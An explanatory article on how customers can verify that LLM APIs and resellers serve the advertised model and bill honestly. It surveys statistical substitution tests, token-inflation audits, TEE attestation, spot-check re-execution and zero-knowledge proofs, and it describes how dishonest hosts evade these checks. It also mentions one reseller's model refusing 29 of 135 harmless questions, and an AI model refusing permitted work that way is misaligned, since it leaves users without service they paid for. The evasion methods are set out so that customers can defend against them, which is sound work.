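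Other differences are harder to undo. A host may penalise repeated words, add default instructions, or choose its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the answers are. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, argues that a fair test has to accept all of these. It lists 16 to 19 legitimate ways to run each model and sets the thresholds so that none of them would cause more than 5% false alarms. With thresholds that lenient, adapted versions of the equality and rank tests never caught a host that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model.

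The company's own method relies on the idea that a change in settings affects all the answers a little, while a substitute model writes a few very odd ones. A local copy of the promised model reads each answer and gives it a score:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t under the copy's probabilities, Hₜ is the expected surprise for that token, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. The program finds the temperature that centres the whole batch's scores on zero, which cancels much of the effect of the host's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

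The method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, settings and substitute tested. Its false positive rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest endpoints. However, when the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, served by its developer with default settings, the method never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This is worrying because a host looking for a cheap replacement that customers won't notice might well choose the previous version.

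### Testing a closed model bought from a reseller

A customer who buys a closed model from a reseller can compare it with the model on the owner's API, which serves as the trusted reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap test for this case, with five short prompts that ask the model to pick from a few options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each tends to pick different options.

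The tester asks the owner's API each question 1,000 times and stores the results, which cost between $0.06 and $0.96 for the four models that the team priced. Each later check of a reseller takes 50 answers per question, or 250 in total, and costs less than $0.05. For each question, a standard chi-squared test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sources are the same. The tester then combines the five p-values:

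T = (1/5) Σ tan(π(½ − pⱼ)).

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to this sum and a very small one adds a lot, so one revealing question is enough for a rejection. For example, if four questions give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005. With 250 requests, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models, averaged over honest service and 15 possible substitutes.

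Miao and colleagues can also estimate how much of the traffic goes to a substitute. If the promised model picks an option with probability θ₀ and the substitute picks it with probability θ₁, a service that diverts a share π of its requests picks it with probability

(1 − π)θ₀ + πθ₁.

The program searches for the value of π that best fits the answers. In simulations with an even split, the typical error was about six percentage points after 250 requests and three after 1,000.

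The test is less reliable when the reseller changes the settings. Some small changes, such as a neutral instruction or a slightly different temperature, often made genuine GPT, GLM and DeepSeek services fail. When the host told a DeepSeek model to answer directly or in lowercase, it passed at most 1% of the time. The five questions are also easy to recognise, so a dishonest reseller could send only those to the real model.

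### What audits of resellers found

Researchers often use resellers because a model's owner doesn't sell in their country or charges more than they can afford. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for "shadow APIs", resellers that get around regional restrictions and don't say where their answers come from. They collected the addresses that published code for papers from two 2024 conferences sent requests to, then searched GitHub for other projects with the same addresses. They found 17 such services in 187 papers. Fifteen had no identifiable company behind them, and four of the 17 have since closed.

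The team audited three of the services, each offering the same eight models. It sent the 24 endpoints questions designed to distinguish between models and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, one service's GPT-4o-mini looked like a small open Qwen model, and two services' versions of a DeepSeek reasoning model looked like DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

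The fingerprint test wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time in a trial where the team knew the real models. If that rate holds for the resellers, false alarms would explain fewer than one of the 11 failures. But the test can correctly detect a substitution and still misidentify the substitute. It matched two services' GPT-5 to a small open model with 9 billion parameters, yet both services scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics contest. A model that small could hardly have done so well, so the services were probably running something else, at least for the mathematics questions.

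A clinic that tested only a model's identity could miss a large drop in accuracy. Google's own API for Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The three resellers' versions each scored about 37%, although all three matched Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut its reasoning short to save money.

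Newer models have the same problem. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with factual and reasoning questions that the real models get right and cheaper ones tend to miss. On one service, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through Anthropic's API. They flagged seven of the ten cheapest services and two of the other ten. Cheap resellers look riskier, but if price made no difference, a gap this large would still come up about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy.

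A service that passes the test once may not pass it later. When Wu's team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 combinations of service and model had gained or lost a flag. One service that had matched the official GPT-6 Astra was now 25 points behind it. It sometimes said that nobody had yet won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and at other times answered the same question correctly, which could happen if some requests were going to an older model. The test can also miss partial substitution. In simulations where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna replaced Astra in a quarter of requests, it raised a flag only 4% of the time.

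### Why a failed test doesn't prove intent

These tests measure behaviour, which can change for many reasons besides a deliberate swap. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after they removed an instruction about when to refuse. One reseller's answers read as though they came through a coding tool, which adds its own instructions. Another reseller's model declined 29 of 135 harmless questions, but its other answers were no worse than the official ones.

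The reseller may itself be a victim. It may buy from another reseller, which buys from a third, and the customer can't tell which of them changed the model. Some mismatches don't obviously save anyone money. Two of the services that Zhang's team audited sold Gemini 2.0 Flash but apparently delivered the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues call such a mismatch a "deceptive model claim", but they say the term doesn't establish what the operator intended.

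The difference matters if the clinic wants compensation, because OpenAI's contract, for example, lifts its limit on damages only for wilful misconduct. A service that answers famous test questions very well but similar unpublished ones poorly would look much more suspicious than one that is equally bad at both. To prove intent, the clinic would probably still need the host's routing records or an employee's testimony.

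### When the owner is the only source

All of these tests need something to compare the service with, and a customer who buys a closed model directly from its owner has no independent copy to use.

Such a customer can still look for changes because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the trusted answers can come from the same API at an earlier date. The clinic could save 250 answers when it signs the contract and compare them with a new set every month. It would need a stricter threshold, because 12 monthly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing the rate by 12, to about 0.4% per test, brings the yearly risk back to about 5%, but the tests would then miss more real changes.

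Answers may also change for innocent reasons, since owners often update models and server software. The test is most useful when the contract fixes the version and requires notice of changes, because the clinic then has reason to question an unexplained difference. The test would not detect a cheaper model that the owner had served from the first day, because the saved answers would come from that model too.

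### Disclosed and covert routing

A provider can honestly send a request to another model if it tells the customer. Anthropic, for example, notifies the customer when it passes a flagged Claude Fable 5 request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The customer can then count these cases, complain about them, or take the work elsewhere. If a provider switches models secretly, the customer pays for one model, gets another, and has no reason to check the answer more carefully.

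A statistical test of the answers alone can't distinguish disclosed switching to an older model from undisclosed switching, because both produce a mixture of two models. A customer can set aside the answers that came with a notice of the switch and test the rest, which should all come from the advertised model. Harmless questions about colours and numbers shouldn't trigger a safety filter, so if those answers look like the older model's, the disclosed rule for switching doesn't explain them.

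Some hosts instead announce that they switch to a named backup model when they are busy. Miao and colleagues' estimate of π suits this case well because the possible substitute is already known. If a host says that it uses the backup for 5% of requests and the estimate is 30%, the customer can raise that discrepancy with the host. The estimate covers only the test requests, so a test at night may miss substitutions that a host makes on busy afternoons. The clinic should therefore test during its working hours.

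Even when the host discloses its rule, customers still rely on the host to send the notices. If Anthropic sent some requests to the older model without a notice, a direct customer would need trusted samples of Fable 5 to detect it, which only Anthropic can supply.

### Recounting the input tokens

Customers know what they sent, so the input token count on a bill should be easy to check. Wu and colleagues sent the same requests to resellers and to the official APIs and compared the input token counts they reported. For one question, OpenAI's API reported 36 input tokens, while three resellers reported about 4,417. Five of the 20 resellers reported at least 4,200 extra tokens for some requests, and one of them reported almost 60,000.

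Most of the extra tokens were "cached", meaning the server had processed the same text before and usually charges less for it. This would fit a reseller that puts long hidden instructions in front of every request, or one that adds a fixed amount to the count.

Six resellers let customers read their account balance automatically, and at all six the charge matched the reported tokens and the listed prices to the cent. One of the six was also among the five with large surpluses, so its customers paid the advertised rate for thousands of tokens they hadn't sent. Checking the arithmetic on the invoice would not reveal this. Comparing the token count with the official API's count for the same request costs a few cents and does reveal the surplus, although it doesn't show whether the extra text exists.

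### Counting reasoning that nobody shows

Output is harder to check because customers can't see most of the tokens produced by models that reason before answering. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* gives an example with 2,624 reasoning tokens and a little over 300 tokens in the visible answer, so the customer could count only about a tenth of the output it paid for.

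*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways a host can inflate charges for hidden reasoning. In *naive* inflation, the host reports more tokens than the model produced. In *adaptive* inflation, the host pads the reasoning with cheap or irrelevant text, so the token count is accurate but the customer pays for filler. An audit would therefore have to check both that the tokens exist and that they contributed to the answer. The paper also describes how a host can inflate the number of hidden model and tool calls made by an AI agent.

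To verify the number of hidden reasoning tokens, *CoIn* (2025) has the host commit to them cryptographically and then reveal their embeddings. An auditor checks the embeddings against the commitment to confirm the count, and also checks whether the reasoning is related to the answer. This requires the host's cooperation. *Predictive Auditing* avoids that requirement by training a model to estimate from the question and answer how long the reasoning should have been. Another method is to send a series of requests and keep a running total of the differences between reported and expected counts. If the host is honest, the total should fluctuate around zero, while a steady rise suggests overcharging.

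*Token Inflation* (2026) attacked all of these methods and got past each one.

| Method | How a dishonest host gets round it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments and a relevance check (*CoIn*) | It reuses old reasoning or invents plausible reasoning, and commits to that | Counts inflated by 1,469% on average, undetected |
| Predicted reasoning length | It rewrites answers, adds words that raise the estimate, or supplies misleading training data | Higher predicted counts, which make an inflated bill look normal |
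| Running total of differences | It overstates some counts and understates others | Net inflation of 50.85%, even with all the reasoning visible |

At the average rate for *CoIn*, a host could bill 2,624 reasoning tokens as about 41,000. *Token Inflation* traces the failures to the same problem, which is that the evidence can't show what the auditor wants to know. For instance, a commitment proves that the host has fixed a list of tokens, but the host could have written that list after the model finished.

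Simple checks may still deter lazy cheating. A clinic could record the reasoning count for each letter and query any sudden rise. If it uses a reseller, it could also send the same 50 letters to the owner's API and compare the average counts, if its privacy rules allow. This would probably expose a reseller that overstates its counts by half, but not one that adds 5%, because answers naturally vary by more than that. A clinic that buys from the owner has no second count to compare. It could negotiate a fixed price per letter, which would remove the reason to inflate the count but give the host more reason to use a cheaper model.

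### Paying hosts so that cheating gains little

A user who can't reliably catch cheating can try to make it unprofitable. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) models this as a repeated game in which a user distributes T requests over time among several competing hosts. Each host can run a cheaper model or pad its answers with meaningless tokens, and will do so if that increases its profit. The user sets rules in advance for which host gets the next requests and what it earns.

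The name recalls a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by lying about what the item is worth. Cao and colleagues prove a comparable result for model services. Under their rules, the user gets roughly the benefit that the second-best host could offer. The best host keeps its advantage over the second-best as profit, which gives it a reason to stay honest. They also prove that no other rules can guarantee the user a better result in the long run.

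The rules don't remove the temptation completely. The most a host can gain by departing from honest behaviour grows no faster than

T^(1 − ε) log T,

where ε is a number between 0 and ½ that the designer of the rules chooses. Dividing by T gives the possible gain per request, which shrinks as the number of requests grows. With ε = 0.4, going from 10,000 requests to a million reduces this limit to about a quarter of its earlier value. The result is therefore more useful to a company with millions of requests than to a clinic with a few thousand letters a year.

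The scheme also needs several hosts that compete. If a dozen hosts serve an open-weight model, the second-best host may be nearly as good as the best, so the user loses little. If only one company sells the model the clinic wants, the second-best offer is a different model, and the guarantee may not be worth much. Hosts could presumably also weaken the guarantee by secretly agreeing to lower their quality, as colluding bidders can in an auction.

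The user must also be able to judge what the answers are worth. The clinic could have a doctor grade a random sample of summaries, which takes time but needs no trusted copy, log probabilities or token recount. A host that delivered equally good summaries from a cheaper model would earn just as much under this scheme. That may be fine for a customer who cares only about results, but not for a clinic that has to record which model handled its patients' letters.

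## Using secure hardware to prove what ran

If a clinic has to record which model handled its patients' letters, the answers give it only statistical evidence of which model that was. A server with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, can provide more direct evidence. The server's chips record which software they loaded and sign the record with a key that the host isn't supposed to be able to copy.

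### How remote attestation works

*Remote attestation* lets a distant user check that signed record. If the clinic's host uses processors from Intel and graphics chips (GPUs) from NVIDIA, both with TEEs, the check runs roughly as follows:

1. When the protected part of the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is called the *measurement*.
2. The clinic's computer sends the server a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
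3. The processor puts the measurement, the nonce and a public encryption key into a report and signs it with a secret key tied to the chip. The GPU signs a report on its own state.
4. The clinic's computer checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and makes sure that the manufacturers haven't revoked them.
5. It compares the measurement with a *reference value*, the hash that the correct software should have.
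6. If the two match, it encrypts the letter so that only the measured software can read it.

The nonce stops the host from replaying an old report, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. The encryption in step 6 stops the host from showing an honest machine's report and then having a different machine read the letter.

The measurement taken at startup usually doesn't cover the model, because the server's software loads the weights later. That software can hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the signed report. A user can trust this hash because they have already checked the software that computed it. The software could also hash hidden instructions and temperature settings and add those hashes to the report. It could count the tokens it generates and sign the total, which would be much better evidence for a bill than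 a count supplied by the host.

### Why a hash is not enough for a secret model

The procedure works only if the clinic has a reliable reference value. If the server's software is open source, anyone can build it and compute the hash, provided the same source code always produces exactly the same file. If only the finished program is public, anyone can hash the program directly.

The same check works for open weights. When a host rents out a DeepSeek model, the clinic can compare the hash in the attestation report with the hash of the file DeepSeek released. If the two match, the server loaded that file. An 8-bit copy, which the statistical tests mostly missed, would have a different hash.

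With a closed model, only the owner can compute the reference hash that customers check against. According to Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (2026), the customer can then confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". An owner that wanted to sell a cheap model under an expensive model's name could publish the cheap model's hash, and every check would succeed. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble argued in 2004 that users care about a program's properties, but a hash only identifies the program.

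If the owner publishes the hash when the clinic signs the contract, the clinic can detect any later change to the model by comparing two short strings, instead of collecting 250 answers a month and allowing for false alarms. It can also confirm that a reseller runs the file the owner committed to. But the clinic can't tell from the hash how large the model is, whether the owner quantized it before computing the hash, or whether the model achieved its advertised safety score.

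### Attaching a test score to a secret file

Imamura's answer is to run a test on the secret file inside a TEE and have the hardware sign the result together with the file's hash. He calls this an *attestable audit*. Suppose the owner advertises a score of 94% on a public safety test:

1. A testing organisation publishes an audit program with the questions and settings. Anyone can compute the program's measurement.
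2. The owner loads the program and its secret weights into a TEE that includes a GPU. The program hashes the weights, puts the questions to the model and calculates the score.
3. The hardware signs a certificate that covers the audit program's measurement, the hash of the weights, the settings and the score.
4. Months later, the clinic connects to the owner's service. The server runs open-source software in a TEE, and its attestation report includes the hash of the weights it has loaded.
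5. The clinic checks the signatures, compares both programs with their public versions, and confirms that the certificate and the server's report contain the same weights hash.

If everything matches, the model that will summarise the letters is the one that scored 94%, and the clinic has never seen its weights. The owner can't get the certificate with a strong model and then serve a weak one. This also stops a host that recognises famous test questions from sending only those to the genuine model, because the same file processes both the test and the letters.

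The certificate proves only that the test ran and what result it produced. A genuine score can still overstate the model's ability, because the owner may have trained the model on the public test questions.

Imamura built a much smaller system than this, a prototype that takes a Python script, checks its syntax, scans it for security flaws with a tool called Bandit, and produces a certificate tied to the script's hash. The prototype runs in Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program. He only sketches how the design would work for language models. The design also covers owners who keep their server software secret. A TEE compiles the secret source code and signs a statement linking it to the compiled program, so an audit of the source also applies to the program the server runs.

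In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves had no GPU, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU server, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. At that speed, an audit that generates 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, which is far too slow for serving customers but tolerable for a test that the owner runs once per model version.

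The quantized model answered 51.4% of a set of exam questions correctly, while the full-precision version on the GPU answered 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a shorter context. Their design allows an owner to audit a quantized copy and serve the full model, with a signed record that the copy was made from the full model. The customer would then have a score for a model they aren't using, and the 7.5-point gap is a good reason to insist on a test of the served model.

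Two features of this earlier design would help the clinic. The auditor can encrypt the test questions so that the owner never sees them, which makes it harder for the owner to train the model on the test, although the clinic would have to trust the auditor's choice of questions. The service also signs a record linking each answer to its prompt, the model's hash and the model's audit result. If a summary turned out to be dangerously wrong, the clinic could use that record to show a regulator which model had written it.

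### Owners can choose which results to show

An owner that controls the audit can run it many times and publish only the best result. Imamura calls this *selective disclosure*, and his protocol doesn't prevent it. Every certificate the owner shows is authentic, but the customer doesn't know how many others the owner withheld.

Suppose a model gives safe answers 90% of the time, and each audit draws 500 questions at random from a large pool. Its score will vary by chance by about 1.3 percentage points from one audit to the next. If the owner runs 20 audits and presents only the highest score, the certificate will typically show about 92.5%. The owner can raise the score much more by choosing an easier test, or by adding an instruction that makes the model refuse anything doubtful during the audit and removing it for normal service.

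Imamura therefore advises customers to specify the audit they require instead of accepting whatever certificate the owner presents. For a language model, that means naming the version of the test, the instructions placed before each question, the temperature and the number of runs. The customer should also choose the random seed, the number that determines which questions the program draws, after the owner has committed to a weights hash. The owner would then gain almost nothing by repeating the audit with the same seed.

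A single clinic can't realistically dictate a test to a large AI company, but a group of hospitals or a regulator could publish one specification for everybody. A missing certificate would then count against the owner.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Both audit designs need a TEE that can hold the whole model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that large models don't fit, especially during fine-tuning, when memory has to hold gradients and other working data as well as the weights. In their system, AFTUNE, the host does the work on ordinary GPUs and records hashes along the way. A TEE later repeats a small part of the calculation to check it.

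A language model calculates in layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. AFTUNE divides a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few training steps. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and training it on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps. If each block covers four layers and eight steps, the run has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks.

The host stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and commits to them by sending their hashes to the customer. The customer then picks some blocks at random. For each one, a TEE at the host's data centre loads the stored numbers and the relevant weights, checks them against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The customer learns whether the block passed but never sees the weights.

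The host computes all the hashes itself, but it can't fake one block without creating a mismatch inside that block or at its edges, because each block's output is the next block's input. The chain begins with the customer's own training data and a base-model hash that the host must publish before the contract. AFTUNE therefore shows that the host used the committed file faithfully, but not what that file contained.

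The same method works for inference, with one pass through the layers instead of many training steps. The table shows the overhead for the two language models Jin and colleagues tested, across several block sizes.

| Cost | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fine-tuning time | 18–36% | 11–28% |
| Storage per 2,048 training examples | 131–201 GB | 179–304 GB |
| Time to check one fine-tuning block | 21–76 seconds | 30–122 seconds |
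| Extra time per inference request | 4–14% | 7–15% |
| Storage per inference request | 0.8–3.8 MB | 0.9–3.2 MB |
| Time to check an inference request | 6–13 seconds | 18–27 seconds |

Larger blocks need less recording but take longer to check. Training with AdamW, a common method that keeps more working data, raised the extra time for Llama from 21% to 33% at the same block size.

The inference figures are probably optimistic for the clinic. Jin and colleagues treat each request as a single step, but a model writing a summary makes a new pass for every token, so a long answer would presumably need more storage and checking.

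Another problem is that two machines doing the same calculation get slightly different results because of rounding, so the TEE has to accept small differences. Jin and colleagues found that at the usual two bytes per number, a dishonest host could sometimes hide changes to the output within that tolerance. They recommend at least four bytes for inference, which shrinks the rounding errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 but doubles the memory needed for the weights, to 280 gigabytes for the clinic's 70-billion-parameter model.

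The clinic would also need to agree how long the host keeps the stored numbers, since they derive from patients' letters.

### How many checks are enough

If a share f of the blocks is false and the customer checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false block is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the blocks are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. They work about as well for a million blocks as for 10,000. Jin and colleagues measured 48 seconds per check for Llama with mid-sized blocks. At that rate, 300 checks would take one TEE four hours, and several TEEs could share the work.

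Checking blocks can catch a dishonest host with far fewer requests than testing the answers alone. Suppose the host sends 1% of the clinic's requests to a cheaper model. Every block in a diverted request is false, so the clinic needs to check only one block per request, and checking 300 requests gives it a 95% chance of catching the host. A statistical comparison that needs 250 answers to detect a host diverting every request would need about 2.5 million to detect this one.

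Spot checks are much weaker against rare, targeted changes. If one block in 100,000 is false, 300 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding it. Jin and colleagues calculate that a host that skips a quarter of the training steps has an 87.3% chance of being caught when the customer checks 5% of the blocks. But someone who plants a hidden behaviour by altering 10% of the weights at a single step may affect only one block in 128, in which case checking half the blocks gives only a 50% chance of catching it. Customers can therefore rely on a sample to detect a host skipping work, but would need to check every block to guard against sabotage.

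The host must also be unable to guess which blocks the customer will check. Jin and colleagues advise waiting until the run is over to check any blocks, because a host that sees early checks could learn the customer's habits and cheat on blocks the customer is unlikely to check.

### What protected GPUs cost in speed

Large models can now run inference inside a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that protection didn't extend across several GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 229-billion-parameter model in protected mode on four and eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. Protection slowed the model by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight.

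These figures are for carefully tuned software. Without tuning, the slowdown was 30 to 40%. In ordinary mode, a GPU can start on the next token while the server is still copying the last one back to the processor. Protected mode makes the GPU wait for each copy to finish, which cut a small model's output by 34 to 39% on standard software. A patch that does the copying in the background removes nearly all of that loss. The processor also has to encrypt every command it sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In a test with another small model, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which lengthened a 4.5-millisecond step by 2.3 milliseconds and cut output by a third. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. With several GPUs, the chips must also encrypt the data they send one another, and software changes can't completely avoid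 this.

Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, and they didn't measure the time that attestation takes. Other teams found larger losses on NVIDIA's older H100. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8%. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that total output fell by 15.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17.5% for one with 30 billion, and that users waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token. A host with that drop in output would need roughly a fifth more machines to do the same work.

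Running the whole model in a TEE on the newest chips may therefore add less overhead than AFTUNE's recording, and it covers every request instead of a sample. AFTUNE is still useful when a host's chips have no TEE or a training job runs across many machines.

### A service that already works this way

Apple has run an attested AI service, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log can read it. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without others noticing. The device performs the check automatically and refuses to send data if it fails.

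Apple promised to publish every production software image, including the operating system and applications, within 90 days of logging it. A device may therefore trust software that no outsider has inspected yet, but Apple can't hide that software afterwards. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders download each release, run it on a Mac and modify it. Apple pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

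In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's own security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only software it has approved. NVIDIA confirmed that its protected GPUs were in use there. Apple can therefore check the software running on Google's machines, which is the kind of check the clinic wants from its host.

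The guarantees mainly concern privacy, however. Researchers can confirm that the software doesn't keep users' data, and can run it with demonstration models that Apple supplies. They learn little from this about how well the production model performs or whether it matches any advertised score. Checking that would take something like an attestable audit.

### Attacks by someone with access to the machine

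Attestation depends on the chip's key staying secret. In the TEE.fail attack, made public in October 2025, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, observed the encrypted traffic and extracted attestation keys. Imamura notes that the equipment cost less than $1,000. A host with such a key could sign a report for any software, and the clinic's checks would all succeed. Two other attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke similar protections on servers with an older type of memory.

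Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. The reply makes sense for a customer that trusts its cloud provider's physical security and worries about hackers. It is much less reassuring for the clinic, because the host it wants to check has the machine in its own building.

When a protected copy is on the clinic's premises, the owner bears the risk. The clinic has physical access to the hardware, so an employee who defeated the TEE might be able to copy the weights.

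Imamura advises running audits on machines owned by a company with no reason to cheat either side, such as a large cloud provider. This works less well when the cloud provider also owns the model or resells it. As further precautions, Apple keeps a permanent public-style ledger of the Google hardware in its service and, for the most sensitive components, requires attestation based on chips from at least two independent vendors. It also hides users' identities from the system that assigns requests, so an attacker who has compromised one server can't steer a particular person's data to it.

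Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that customers can choose which to trust. A forger would then have to break more than one TEE, but the owner would expose its weights to all of them, and breaking any one could leak the weights. Cryptographic proofs would avoid the need to trust a chip maker, but they require thousands of times as much computation as running the model.

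When a manufacturer discovers that attackers have compromised its chips, it can revoke the affected certificates. Audit results signed under those certificates then fail verification, and the owner has to rerun the audits on repaired machines. Revocation protects customers only after someone has noticed the compromise.

### Who has to act

The clinic can check the evidence itself, but the host and the owner have to produce it. The host has to run the model on suitable hardware, tune the software and give customers the attestation reports. The owner has to publish a hash of the weights and run the audit that its customers specify. If either refuses, the clinic can only use the statistical tests.

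Owners have their own reason to adopt this hardware, because it can also protect their weights. An owner can encrypt its weights and release the key only to a server that proves it is running approved software, so a host or customer can run the model without being able to read the weights. Google already ships Gemini to customers' premises inside confidential virtual machines. An owner with such a system could also give customers the attestation reports with little extra work. Owners are more likely to object for commercial reasons, because a published hash would prevent them from quietly changing the model.

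A clinic that buys through a gateway also needs the gateway's cooperation. Gateways normally read each request to choose a host and calculate the charge. For attestation to work end to end, the gateway would have to forward letters that the clinic had encrypted for one particular server, and it could not send them to any other.

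## Using zero-knowledge proofs to check a secret model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host show that an answer came from one particular set of secret weights. The clinic can check the proof on an ordinary computer without trusting whoever made the host's chips. But the fastest proofs of 2026 take dozens of times as much computation as producing the answer, while TEEs slow a well-tuned model by only a few per cent.

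### What the host proves

The usual protocol, which Gong, Liu and Li (2026) describe in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, has four steps:

1. The owner publishes the model's architecture A (how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect) and a commitment C to the weights.
2. The user sends a prompt x.
3. The host runs the model and returns an answer y with a proof π.
4. The user's computer runs a verification program on A, C, x, y and π, and the program accepts or rejects.

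The host proves that some weights W exist for which

Com(W) = C and f_A(W, x; s) = y.

Com turns weights into a commitment, and f_A is the calculation that the architecture defines. The public seed s fixes the random choices the model makes when it picks tokens, so each prompt has only one correct answer.

Only someone who holds the weights can carry out step 3, but the clinic can carry out step 4 alone, even years later. The proof also works when the letters pass through a gateway that reads them. If the gateway switched the model or added instructions to the prompt, the proof would not match the clinic's request.

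### How a short proof covers a long calculation

Most of a language model's work consists of adding up products of weights and other numbers. Many proof systems check these sums with a method from the early 1990s called *sumcheck*. Suppose the host claims that 2²⁴ terms, about 16.8 million, add up to S. It numbers the terms with 24 binary digits and finds a polynomial g that gives each term when its digits are put in:

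S = Σ g(b₁, b₂, …, b₂₄), with every b equal to 0 or 1.

The host first sums over every digit except the first, which leaves a simple polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. The clinic checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = S, picks a random number r₁, and asks the host to prove that the sum with the first digit set to r₁ equals g₁(r₁). They repeat this for each remaining digit. After 24 rounds, the claim about 16.8 million terms is reduced to a claim about one value, g(r₁, …, r₂₄). The host can use its commitment to prove that value without revealing the weights.

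If S is wrong, the host has to send a wrong polynomial in at least one round. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so they will almost certainly differ at the random number. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁴.

In practice, the host computes the numbers itself by hashing its messages so far, instead of waiting for the clinic to pick them. Hashing makes the numbers unpredictable enough and lets anyone check the finished proof later. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, such as turning scores into probabilities, the host proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. Systems that keep the weights secret also mask the messages with random values.

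### What proofs cost

In 2024 a system called zkLLM proved an answer from a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof of about 200 KB. The sequence was 2,048 tokens long, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). A year later, Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT* cut the proving time for the much smaller GPT-2 to about 25 seconds. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) notes that zkGPT didn't yet handle long answers.

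Two systems released in November 2026 work on much larger models. Anthropic announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and Solberg of MoonMath.ai released Sable.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes | About 200 KB | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 25 seconds | About 101 KB | Yes |
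| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 221 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens, on one GPU | About 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU | 134.8 MiB | No |

Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, but its proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the same text as input.

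These requirements are easier for a small customer to meet than for a large host. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request takes 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. A clinic with 3,000 such letters a year would pay less than $200, or perhaps twice that for its 70-billion-parameter model. It would also need to store about 400 gigabytes of proofs and use 19 seconds of processor time to check each one. A host that proved every answer for millions of users would need dozens of times as many machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concluded in June that such systems were early-stage infrastructure and could not simply replace ordinary high-volume serving. The November systems are faster, but not fast enough to change that conclusion.

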